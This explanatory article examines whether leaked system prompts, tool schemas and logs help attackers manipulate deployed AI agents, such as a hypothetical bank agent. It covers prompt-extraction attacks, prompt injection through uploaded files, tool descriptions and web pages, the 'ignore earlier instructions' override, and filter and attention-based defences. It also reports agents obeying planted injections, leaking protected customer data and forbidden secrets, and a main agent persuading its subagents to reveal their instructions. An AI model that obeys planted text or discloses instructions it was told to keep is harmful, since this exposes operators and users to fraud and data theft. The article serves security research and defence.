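# Do leaked prompts, training data and logs help attackers manipulate a deployed AI system?

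## What does an AI deployment keep hidden, and what could an attacker do with it?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. Companies usually build products around a model instead of offering it to the public on its own. The same model may answer a bank's customers in one product and write software in another. A *deployment* is one model as offered in one product, together with the instructions, tools, filters and data that the operator (the company running the product) adds to it.

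Operators keep much of the material behind a deployment private. The *system prompt* contains the operator's instructions. The software places it before the conversation and usually does not show it to the user. *Tool schemas* give the name, description and argument list a model needs to call an outside program, such as a payment system. *Fine-tuning data* are the examples a developer or operator uses to adapt a pretrained model to a task, a style or a safety policy. *Conversation logs* record what users sent and what the system returned, including tool calls and sometimes the model's intermediate reasoning.

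Collections of leaked system prompts circulate openly on the web, but how much this matters for security is less clear. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of risks published by the software-security foundation OWASP, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. But it also describes how disclosing a bank's internal limits could help an attacker get round them. These points can both be true, because the risk depends on how much the leak helps the attacker and what other defences the system has.

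### One request to a bank's agent

Suppose a bank's app includes a customer-service agent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model selects, and puts the results into the next prompt. The bank's agent has ordinary parts, similar to those of the agent in *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a test environment for banking agents. That agent has a library of 698 internal policy documents and 17 tools, with which it can check a caller's identity, change a PIN, unfreeze a card or move money.

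Suppose a customer tells a bank's AI agent that the bank charged her a $35 late fee while she was in hospital, and asks for the money back. She has already had one fee refunded this year. Before her message reaches the model, the bank's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which she doesn't see. The prompt sets out the agent's role, tone and rules: check identity before discussing an account, refund at most one late fee a year unless a policy document allows more, pass any suspicion of fraud to a human, and do not reveal these instructions.

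The tool schemas follow. One describes a tool for crediting an account, lists its arguments (account number, amount and reason code), and states that credits above $100 need a supervisor's approval. The schemas are private, and the calls the model makes with them usually are too. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, point out that many interfaces show only the final answer or a summary of the action, so a user may never see the values the model wrote into a tool call. They also assume that an attacker can often infer the fields from documentation or from how the application behaves.

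After confirming the customer's identity, the agent searches the policy library and retrieves the bank's private internal page on fees. Under an exception on that page, customers who were in hospital can get up to three fees refunded per year, and the agent doesn't have to ask for proof if the total is under $100. The customer has also uploaded a letter from the hospital without being asked. The model receives the letter in the same prompt as the bank's own rules, although the bank neither wrote nor checked it.

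The system then tells the customer that the $35 is back on her account. This reply is the only step she is meant to see, but it still lets her guess that a hospital stay outweighs the usual limit. More generally, OWASP says attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application and watching what it does.

Last, the bank's software writes a log entry. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, defines fields for the system instructions, the search query and the retrieved documents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also lets operators record the full tool schemas. A single entry can therefore hold everything that was private at the earlier steps, along with the customer's data. The bank still has a good reason to keep this information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C,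 technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises operators to consider logging full inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed calls can reveal them.

Fine-tuning data don't appear in this exchange. If the bank adapted its model on transcripts from its best human staff, those transcripts shaped the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) before the customer wrote. An outsider who suspects that a particular transcript was used can try *membership inference*, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data.

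### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is an input a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer or operator forbids. A bank customer who talks the agent into disclosing a stranger's balance has jailbroken it. *Prompt injection* means adding instructions to the model's input that override the wishes of the operator or the user. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, and the attack may also be a jailbreak. In indirect injection, a third party hides them in content the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or the hospital letter. The victim is often the user, as NIST notes, because the agent is working on the user's behalf when it reads the planted text.

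Both attacks are possible because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. In a database, a programmer can mark a customer's input so that the engine will never execute it as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent, since it computes the next token from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The phone companies fixed the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel, which nobody has yet managed to do with a language model.

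Developers label the parts of the prompt with role tags, which show whether a passage comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. They also train models to give system text more authority than user text, and to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the tags affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag was present. Then they wrapped text written in the style of a user in tool tags. In four open models, the classifier still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, which shows that the style of the passage outweighed its tag.

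Ye and colleagues hid a command in web pages that an agent was summarising. The command was to upload a secret file, and they varied only the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when it rated the command as most user-like.

An indirect injection need not look like an attack, either. Dong and colleagues placed a memo among an agent's working papers, written like a compliance notice, which said that a tool call had to include the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. In 40 of 90 sessions, the models copied protected details into the call even though the operator's instructions forbade it. The profiles were synthetic, and the proposed calls were never sent.

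### Three uses of a leak

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. A *black-box* attacker sees only outputs, a *white-box* attacker knows everything, including the weights, and a *grey-box* attacker is anywhere in between. Ordinary bank customers are in the black-box position. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of support agents at the Brazilian bank Nubank, uses a model to play the customer, with instructions that it does not know internal tool names, IDs or policies beyond those listed for it. A leaked system prompt, schema or log turns a black-box attacker into a grey-box one. The attacker still can't get the weights unless the operator uses a model that anyone can download.

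An attacker with such a leak can look for exceptions in the rules. Someone who has read the invented bank's fee page knows to mention a hospital, keep the total under $100 and stop at three refunds. Every statement the model receives then fits the policy, so it has no unusual input to refuse. *CRAFT*, an automated attacker presented in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), uses a customer-service policy in this way, extracting the passages relevant to its goal and planning the conversation around them. Pai and Xian's test cases include a cash-withdrawal cap that the caller exceeds by only $10 and a 48-hour delay that has not quite ended, and a caller who knew these limits would ask for $10 less or wait.

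An attacker can also use leaked material to learn what trusted text looks like and imitate it. A log from the bank might contain a supervisor's approval note, with its usual phrasing and reference number, and an attacker could put a similar note into an uploaded letter. The best evidence that style matters comes from a different kind of forgery, in which Ye and colleagues attached invented reasoning to forbidden requests. When the reasoning was written in the style of the target model's own, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they had the same arguments reworded to remove that style, the success rate fell to 10%.

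A stolen system prompt would probably not help a forger as much. In the same study, how strongly the model represented a passage as system text depended mainly on its position, declining steadily with distance from the start of the prompt. Inserting system tags further down made no difference. A fake rule in a customer's message necessarily comes late in the prompt. A forger also doesn't always need an example to copy, since the injections that the classifier scored as most user-like all claimed, in plain words, to come from the user.

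Finally, an attacker who holds the system prompt and the schemas can rent the same model, build a copy of the bank's agent and practise attacks on it. This copy is called a *surrogate model*, and an attack *transfers* if it also works on a system other than the one it was built on. Practice makes it easier to carry out an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defences behave. The bank also doesn't see the attempts that fail on the copy, which undercuts the monitoring that David C recommends. But the copy will lack whatever the leak did not include, such as the bank's filters, customer records or fine-tuning, so an attack that works on it may fail on the original.

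Some operators have left database credentials in system prompts, and an attacker who finds them can log in directly without manipulating the model. OWASP separates this scenario from one in which an attacker reads the prompt and then writes an injection to defeat its rules. The operator can fix a leaked password by changing it and storing the new one outside the prompt. A numerical limit falls between these two cases. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states that a user may move $5,000 a day. Knowing the figure gains an attacker little if the payment system enforces the limit. If only the prompt enforces it, anyone who can manipulate the model can exceed it, and the leak only helps them see which rule to target.

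### Measuring what a leak is worth

The usual yardstick is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. For the value of a leak the relevant figure is a difference, to which Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, gave the name *adversarial utility*:

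adversarial utility = ASR with the leaked material − ASR without it

If attackers succeed on 20 of 100 tasks without the bank's system prompt and on 50 with it, the prompt raises their success rate by 30 percentage points. Measuring the rate without the prompt is essential because agents may fail often even then. The four agents that Pai and Xian tested stayed safe in only 49% to 65% of 107 tasks, though Pai and Xian graded strictly and also failed an agent that stalled a fraudster without recognising the fraud.

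A difference between two attack success rates is informative only if the leak caused it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a parallel with a clinical trial, in which nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. In a test of a leak, the treatment arm has the leaked material, the control arm doesn't, and everything else should match. The attack wording should be the same in both arms, except for a slot that contains the leaked text in the treatment arm and is empty in the control arm. A researcher who also rewrites the surrounding request is testing two changes at once. Matching the wording is harder when the attacker uses the leak to plan, since a better plan produces different messages. In that case, the researcher can use the same person or program in both arms, with the same instructions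 and number of tries, and vary only whether the briefing file includes the leak.

An empty slot is still not a sufficient control, because several paragraphs of official-sounding text might sway a model whatever they contain. Ye and colleagues found a similar effect with their forged reasoning, which worked almost as well when the justification was absurd (60%) as when it was plausible (63%). A fair test therefore also needs a control arm that receives a wrong or irrelevant "leak" of similar length and style, such as another bank's system prompt. If this decoy raises the attack's success rate as much as the real prompt does, the secret gave the attacker no advantage, since they could have invented a substitute.

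The number of tries matters more than one might expect. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try succeeds at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Suppose a leak doubles the chance per try from 1% to 2%:

| Tries allowed | ASR without leak | ASR with leak | Adversarial utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 points |
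| 392 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 points |

The same leak can look trivial, then valuable, then trivial again as the attacker gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 tries per request and its rival had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but they do not show which method was better. A study of leaks should give attackers with and without the leak the same number of tries, and report results for more than one number of tries.

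A person, or more often another model, also has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Leak experiments are prone to this problem because attacks that contain pieces of a system prompt tend to draw replies that repeat those pieces, and a judge may mistake the repetition for success. Researchers can guard against this by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, separately for each arm of the experiment.

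## How easily can outsiders recover a system prompt?

An outsider can get a system prompt without breaking into a server, by sending the model a message that gets it to repeat the prompt. This is possible because the operator's software gives the model the whole prompt with every request, and the model can repeat text it receives. In February 2023, people did this to Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and learned its internal codename ("Sydney") and its rules of conduct. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Snapchat's chatbot My AI revealed its prompt the same year.

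Such leaks have since become routine. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which 31 of 36 commercial AI apps were vulnerable to an injection attack called HouYi, which stole the prompts of some. The paper also cites public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that hold the prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor, Devin and Replit, and have over 137,000 "stars" (bookmarks).

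Some developers publish their system prompts. xAI has posted the prompt of its chatbot Grok on GitHub. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding agents, are open source, so anyone can read their prompts in the code.

### Four kinds of attack

The oldest method is to ask the model for its prompt. A direct request often fails, so attackers ask for another task that seems to require the prompt's text, such as a translation, an audit or a programming task. The 2023 paper *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* reported extracting system messages from Claude and Bing Chat despite instructions to keep them secret. In another early test, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), manually written requests exposed nearly the whole prompt of most of the apps, along with files their designers had uploaded.

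A second kind of attack searches for the wording automatically. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) collected sample system prompts and gave each one to a model they controlled. They then looked for a string of tokens that would make the model likely to reply with its own prompt. They chose which tokens to swap using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect that likelihood. Searching for a string that reproduces a whole prompt at once tends to get stuck, so PLeak starts by targeting the first few tokens of each sample prompt and lengthens the target step by step. The attacker sends several of the finished strings to the real application and keeps what the replies have in common. On 50 applications hosted on the platform Poe, this recovered the exact prompt in 68% of cases, compared with 20% for handwritten queries.

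The third approach requires no suspicious messages. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a small model, output2prompt, to reconstruct an application's prompt from its replies. To attack an app, they sent it four ordinary requests, such as to describe itself or suggest situations in which it would be useful, and collected 64 short answers. The method recovered the gist of prompts more reliably than their exact wording. In the main test, on short instructions given to a chat version of Llama 2, the reconstructions scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, but only 21% matched the original word for word.

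The most recent attacks give the job to an AI agent. JustAsk, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Just Ask*, has 28 hand-designed strategies. Half of them fit in a single message, such as a claim to be a safety researcher or a request for the instructions in a different format. The others take several turns, for instance by starting with small disclosures and building up to larger ones. The agent chooses among them with a bandit rule, a formula for dividing a limited number of tries between options with unknown payoffs. It tries the strategy with the highest score:

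score = *r* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *r* is the strategy's success rate so far, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The second term favours strategies the agent has seldom used. The published algorithm allows 20 attempts per model and stops at the first success, so within a single run the rule mainly keeps the agent from repeating strategies.

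Zheng and colleagues compared JustAsk with the older attacks on systems whose true prompt they knew. They included Raccoon, a published catalogue of handwritten requests. The scores below measure similarity of meaning to the true prompt, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon (handwritten requests) | 0.950 | 0.701 | 0.919 | 0.589 |
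| PLeak (optimised strings) | 0.766 | 0.454 | 0.856 | 0.372 |
| output2prompt (ordinary replies) | 0.461 | 0.360 | 0.573 | 0.310 |
| JustAsk (agent) | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.872 | 0.671 |

Handwritten requests did best on the two easier systems, and the agent on the two harder ones. Output2prompt may have done poorly because its original version writes at most 256 tokens, while the prompt in the first two columns had 1,168. Li and colleagues also found that a standard attack recovered less as prompts became longer and more structured.

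The agent's choice of strategies made only a small difference. On Claude Sonnet 4, JustAsk reached a similarity of 0.889 within ten attempts, compared with 0.867 for an agent that picked strategies at random and 0.801 for one that made a plain request.

### Did JustAsk extract 41 hidden prompts?

Zheng and colleagues report that the agent JustAsk extracted the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they attacked in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Thirty-three of the models revealed their prompts after a single request to reflect on their own guidelines. The other eight did so only after the agent spread its attack over several turns.

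For most of these models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with the result, so they counted an extraction as a success if the model's answers agreed with one another. The agent collected answers by repeating a strategy and by switching to different ones, and their average similarity had to be at least 0.7. All 41 models passed at that threshold, but only 73% would have passed at 0.8 and 46% at 0.85.

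Agreement is weak evidence, because a model can give the same answer twice without reading it from a prompt. The paper's worked example compares two answers that both describe a helpful, honest assistant that declines harmful requests. They score 0.891 and so count as a success, but many chat models would describe themselves this way with no system prompt. Zheng and colleagues graded 68% of their extractions as containing only a basic identity and such generic guidelines. They graded another 29% as having detailed structure and specific rules, and only Grok's as verbatim text.

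Some of the models may also have had no hidden prompt to extract. The team reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Developers who use a model this way normally write the system prompt themselves, and here the attacker was in the developer's position. The company hosting the model may add its own prompt, and the Grok result suggests that xAI did. But 29 of the 41 models had openly available weights or were community-made variants, and an agreement score can't show whether their hosts added anything. Testing a model known to have no system prompt would show how high the score goes when there is nothing to extract.

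Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, most often OpenAI. A real system prompt is unlikely to contain that mistake. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to training on the output of other companies' models, so part of what JustAsk extracted probably came from training data rather than from system prompts.

The few checks against known text are more convincing. The prompt JustAsk recovered for one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similarity of 0.94 to text others had obtained by decompiling the program. Both versions contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. For Grok, the similarity to the published prompt was 0.89. Claude Code's main agent disclosed its own instructions after a simple request. Its subagents, which handle narrower tasks, refused at first, but the main agent persuaded them to disclose theirs after the researchers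 told it to use extraction strategies.

In controlled tests, the agreement score also correlated strongly (0.94) with similarity to the true prompt. This supports using the score when a prompt is known to exist, but every one of those tests had a prompt to find. The 41 successes therefore show that JustAsk can get a consistent self-description from almost any model, but not that it exposed 41 operators' secret prompts.

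### A test with a planted secret

In their Nevan study, Serpa and colleagues avoided both problems by writing the system prompt themselves. It contained a random 16-character code and told the model never to reveal it in any form, including through translation or games. An attack succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. A human researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent that used the coding tool OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The software removed the code from every reply before the agent saw the text, so the agent couldn't carry the code from one model to the next.

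The targets were 363 models listed on OpenRouter on October 6, 2026. The agent captured the code from 296 of them, or 86% of the 346 it could test. The other 17 were unavailable or couldn't hold an ordinary text conversation.

The agent first asked each model to translate its instructions into French, and 116 models included the code in the translation although the prompt specifically forbade this. It then asked the remaining models to rewrite the instructions in simpler English, and 67 more revealed the code. Because the agent tried each new technique only on the models that were left, the counts can't show which technique works best. But an attacker needed little skill, since two one-message requests were enough to get the code from half the catalogue.

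The 50 models that did not reveal the code matter more to an operator choosing a model today. About three quarters of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Some earlier models from the same companies, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had revealed it. Working alone, the agent got the code from 59 models in five and a half hours and then stalled. After the researcher began directing it, the agent got the code from only one more model in about 2,700 further conversations.

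These results suggest that the newest models from the leading companies are much harder to extract from, though a stronger attacker might still succeed. Most attempts were single messages, and Serpa and colleagues tested only one attacking agent. A random code is also an unusual secret because the model never needs it to answer a customer and can withhold it completely. A bank's agent has to apply its refund rules and often explain them, which makes them harder to conceal. The exact-match test would also have missed instructions that a model paraphrased.

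### Leaks from live applications

Two larger studies attacked real products. The first tested custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and files and offer in OpenAI's store. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) used a program to send each app the same extraction request and record whether the app revealed its system prompt. According to the abstract, 92.2% of the 14,904 custom GPTs they analysed were vulnerable to system prompt leakage.

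This percentage seems to be based on far fewer apps. The paper's main text gives 92.9%, and its counts by category add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,650 apps. The total is smaller because two catch-all categories, "Other" and "None", held more than 10,000 apps, and the researchers assessed only 200 in each. They chose half of those for their popularity. A sample of 4,650 is still large, and the leak rate was between 89% and 95% in every category. But the scoring was yes-or-no, so it doesn't show how much of each prompt leaked.

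The same request failed on all eight of OpenAI's own ChatGPT models the team tried. According to their own output, the custom GPTs the team examined most closely ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, so apps built on newer models may leak their prompts less often.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, covered more platforms and checked the leaks more carefully. They tested 200 apps on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's store, Poe and services run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each attack ten times. Where they could reach an app's developer, they asked whether the leaked text was genuine. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies contained consistent text and two researchers agreed after reviewing the logs separately. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064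 leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% depending on the platform.

Consistency is better evidence here than in JustAsk because these platforms let developers write a hidden prompt for each app. Every leaked prompt described the app's task and operating rules, which is enough to help someone copy the app. About 5% also revealed workflow details, such as how the app called its tools, and 1.6% contained access secrets. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key for a paid mapping service in the prompt. In 0.8% of cases, the attack exposed a platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections.

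### How well do defences work?

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' study, about 52% of the apps that leaked their prompts had such an instruction. The researchers couldn't read the prompts of the apps that didn't leak, so they couldn't tell how many of those had one too, and such instructions may still prevent some leaks.

Controlled tests suggest that telling a model not to reveal its system prompt helps only a little. Zheng and colleagues gave four frontier models a known system prompt and measured how closely the extracted text resembled it. A general "do not reveal" instruction cut the average similarity by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though it made extraction slightly more accurate with Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described JustAsk's strategies and how to respond to them cut the similarity by 18.4%, to 0.587. The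 models still disclosed some of the content, but it is hard to say how many rules an attacker would learn at that level of similarity.

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In three small open models, successful attacks drew attention away from the defensive instruction, starting with the first word of the reply. The attacker's words had only slightly higher raw scores, but the model converts these scores into weights with an exponential function, which magnifies small differences. The shift in attention is consistent with the failures, but this comparison alone doesn't prove that it causes them.

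Defences of this kind can also fail under repeated attack. Deep and colleagues built an automated attacker that sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve the next ones. It targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the built-in safety filters off and three invented credentials in the system prompt. Security rules in the prompt lasted 49 rounds before a reply exposed nearly everything. Placing rules both before and after the rest of the prompt lasted 277 rounds. Screening the user's messages for attacks failed after 39 rounds, since an attacker can always find new wording. After 25 rounds, all the defences had begun to leak but none had been fully compromised, so a test that stopped there would have made them look safer than they were.

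An *output filter* checks the model's replies for leaks. In the version described in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), a program outside the model blocks any reply that contains the system prompt or a long enough run of words from it. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on systems with an output filter.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact pieces of the prompt, so the scoring was likely to miss any leak that the filter missed. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, acknowledge that paraphrased or encoded text would get past both. Hui and colleagues had already shown a way around such filters in 2024. Their attack makes the application return the prompt in an altered form, such as with the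 words in reverse order, and the attacker then undoes the change.

A filter therefore protects a password better than it protects a policy. If a model translates its instructions into French but leaves an access code unchanged, an exact-match filter can catch the code but will miss the translated rules. An attacker could also have the model encode the password, so it is still safer to keep it out of the prompt.

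More elaborate defences try to detect leaks in other ways or give the model something less useful to repeat. *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a system that uses the probability of a reply to estimate whether it reveals the prompt. If it does, the system generates a new reply with a dummy prompt in place of the real one, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). *PSM* (2025), a paper on another prompt-protection method, describes two related methods, ProxyPrompt and Prompt Obfuscation, which replace the original prompt with a substitute that should produce the same behaviour but means little to a human reader.

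Yang and colleagues compared several of these defences on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They didn't include ProxyPrompt but tested two similar methods, Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec, which replace the written prompt with learned numerical vectors. Another model graded how much the replies revealed and how well the application still answered ordinary questions, both on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the range of average scores across models and methods:

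| Defence | Information leaked (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the wording of the prompt | 5.3–7.1 | 6.0–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| Learned substitutes | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–5.3 |

The substitutes nearly stopped the leaks but made the applications noticeably worse, because training on a limited set of examples didn't capture everything the original prompts did. Yang and colleagues propose keeping the written prompt and adding learned vectors that direct the model's attention back to the defensive instruction. In their tests, this method leaked about as little as the substitutes, and the applications' usability was over 33% better on average. Adding learned vectors requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't do it itself.

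A substitute prompt preserves the model's behaviour, so it also can't hide that behaviour from output2prompt, which works from normal replies and never needs the model to repeat its instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* proposes monitoring a user's messages over time for signs of a coordinated extraction attempt, without looking at the prompt or the replies. Output2prompt would give such a monitor little evidence of an attack, since a new customer might well ask the same four questions.

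## Does knowing the system prompt make attacks more successful?

In most experiments that compare the two, attackers who know a system prompt do better than attackers who don't. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from knowing the prompt, because researchers have often changed the wording of the attack when they revealed the prompt.

The most detailed comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who built an extraction attack called ExtraHerO and used the extracted prompts to attack the same systems. Their main target was OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, running with 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts were about 100 tokens long and only gave the model a role. Higher levels added output formats, tools, multi-step procedures and safety rules. The top level consisted of real prompts from commercial services, some around 4,000 tokens long.

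The ExtraHerO attack starts from a template of a typical system prompt, with blanks for the role, workflow, tools and constraints. One model questions the target, and another compares the replies with the template to find what is still missing, which determines the next question. Once the attack has a rough outline of the prompt, it asks about one part at a time, quoting what it has already recovered so that each question seems like a natural continuation. It stops when the replies add few new words, and starts over when the new material looks invented.

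Li and colleagues then tried a prompt injection whose goal was to make the chatbot print a set phrase. They ran it without any leaked text, and again with the text recovered by ExtraHerO and by five older methods. They also measured how many of the true prompt's structural keywords, such as tool names, domain terms and constraints, each method had recovered:

| Source of the leaked text | Structural keywords recovered | Injection success |
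|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% |
| output2prompt (ordinary replies) | 0.34% | 40.67% |
| PRSA (style and topic of replies) | 4.79% | 52.67% |
| Direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% |
| RTS (asks the model to continue from the prompt's likely first words) | 19.96% | 66.67% |
| T-GPS (repeated redrafting) | 10.38% | 70.67% |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% |

The injection worked on 20 of the 150 prompts without a leak and on 115 with ExtraHerO's text, a gain (adversarial utility) of 63 percentage points. The paper's text gives the smallest gain from any method as 6.67%, but its table shows 27.34 points. The 6.0% improvement in the abstract matches the gap between ExtraHerO and the next-best method, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having a leak.

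### The leak or the wording?

The two arms of this experiment used differently worded attacks. Without a leak, the injection told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and print the phrase. With a leak, the injection asked the model to print the phrase to confirm that it had received the text that followed, which was the extracted prompt. The second wording contains no order to disobey and gives an innocent reason for printing the phrase, so it might have worked better than the first even with some other text attached.

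Some evidence suggests that ordering a system to ignore its instructions makes an attack less effective. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) describes injections against Jev, a system that attaches probabilities to its decisions. Adding such an order to an otherwise identical attack lowered the average probability of the attacker's preferred decision, although most cases barely changed. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) also reports that phrasing significantly affected how often injections succeeded.

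The output2prompt result supports the same conclusion. Its reconstructions recovered only 0.34% of the structural keywords, yet injections that used these reconstructions succeeded three times as often as injections without a leak. Li and colleagues suggest that an injection can succeed despite errors in the extracted text as long as the text exposes the prompt's main constraints. That explanation is hard to reconcile with such low recall, since their keywords include constraints. But output2prompt did recover some of the prompt's general meaning, so its text isn't a true decoy.

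The request's wording can't explain the whole 63-point difference, because the attacks with leaked text all used the same request and their success still ranged from 41% to 77%. Success tended to be higher when the method had recovered more of the prompt, although T-GPS recovered about half as many keywords as RTS and did slightly better. The better reconstructions were also often longer and read more like instructions. The new wording might therefore account for about 27 of the 63 points, and the remaining 36 depend on the content or form of the attached text.

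Li and colleagues didn't include a condition with another application's system prompt, which would have helped to separate the effect of the prompt's content from the effect of its form. The attacker's goal was also only to make the model print a harmless phrase. That breaks few rules an operator would care about, and a model that does it might still refuse to issue a forbidden refund.

An instruction not to reveal the prompt, the operator's usual countermeasure, may not remove the attacker's advantage. In a separate test, such an instruction cut ExtraHerO's keyword recall from 49.9% to 14.6%. That is still about three times PRSA's recall in the main experiment, where injections using PRSA's text succeeded 53% of the time. However, Li and colleagues measured only the quality of these weakened extractions and didn't report injections that used them.

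### Agents that operate a screen

Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that read the screen, click and type to operate graphical interfaces. MobileAgent and AppAgent control phones, BrowserUse and SeeAct work in a web browser, and Agent-S and UFO control desktop computers. The attacker here is a website owner who wants to stop visitors' agents from completing their tasks.

To extract a prompt, the attacker displayed questions as visible text on a page, and the agent typed its answers into a box there. ExtraHerO's keyword recall ranged from 4% on SeeAct to 77% on MobileAgent. The older methods recovered no keywords in 24 of 30 tests, though one of them, T-GPS, matched ExtraHerO's 27% on BrowserUse.

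A separate model then used the extracted prompt to identify an action that would end the agent's task. The malicious page contained an instruction to take only that action when the leaked prompt was used, and to finish immediately and do nothing else when it wasn't. Both messages began with an order to ignore earlier instructions, so their wording was much more similar than in the chatbot test.

The leaked prompts greatly increased the attack's success overall. Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO outperformed earlier extraction methods by an average of 30.5% on agents, but this figure is not a comparison with an attacker who has no prompt.

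On BrowserUse, the attack performed worse. The researchers then found an action for opening a browser tab in the extracted prompt, and used that action to send the agent to a page that trapped it. So an attacker can use a leak to find a second plan when the first one fails. But the second plan was a different attack, so it doesn't change the result of the original comparison. A fair test of the leak's value would also give the attacker without a leak another attempt.

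In these attacks, the useful part of the prompt was the name of an action the agent could take. If an agent's public code reveals such names, an attacker would get the same help without extracting the prompt.

### Coding agents with and without their prompts

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *QueryIPI*, attacking coding agents through the descriptions of their tools. Suppose a programmer connects an outside tool whose description an attacker has written. The model receives that description with every request, so it can carry an injection even if the programmer never uses the tool. The researchers tried to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the programmer had asked for.

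Xie and colleagues built simulated versions of five commercial agents from their leaked internal prompts, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. An attacking model read each internal prompt to find the agent's safety rules, the points where it asks for approval, and the way it runs commands. The attacking model then wrote a malicious tool description in the style of the agent's existing ones. Another model scored the agent's responses from 0 to 100, and the attacking model revised the description for up to 20 rounds. When the agent refused, the attacking model compared the refusal with the internal prompt to identify the rule that caused it.

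The researchers then repeated the procedure without the internal prompt, and once more with a related but different version from a public collection. They tested each agent on 100 combinations of command and user request. The last column shows a handwritten attack from an earlier project:

| Agent | No internal prompt | Exact prompt | Related public prompt | Handwritten attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
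| Cursor | 6% | 93% | 80% | 38% |
| Copilot | 34% | 70% | 85% | 78% |
| Cline | 61% | 71% | 79% | 35% |
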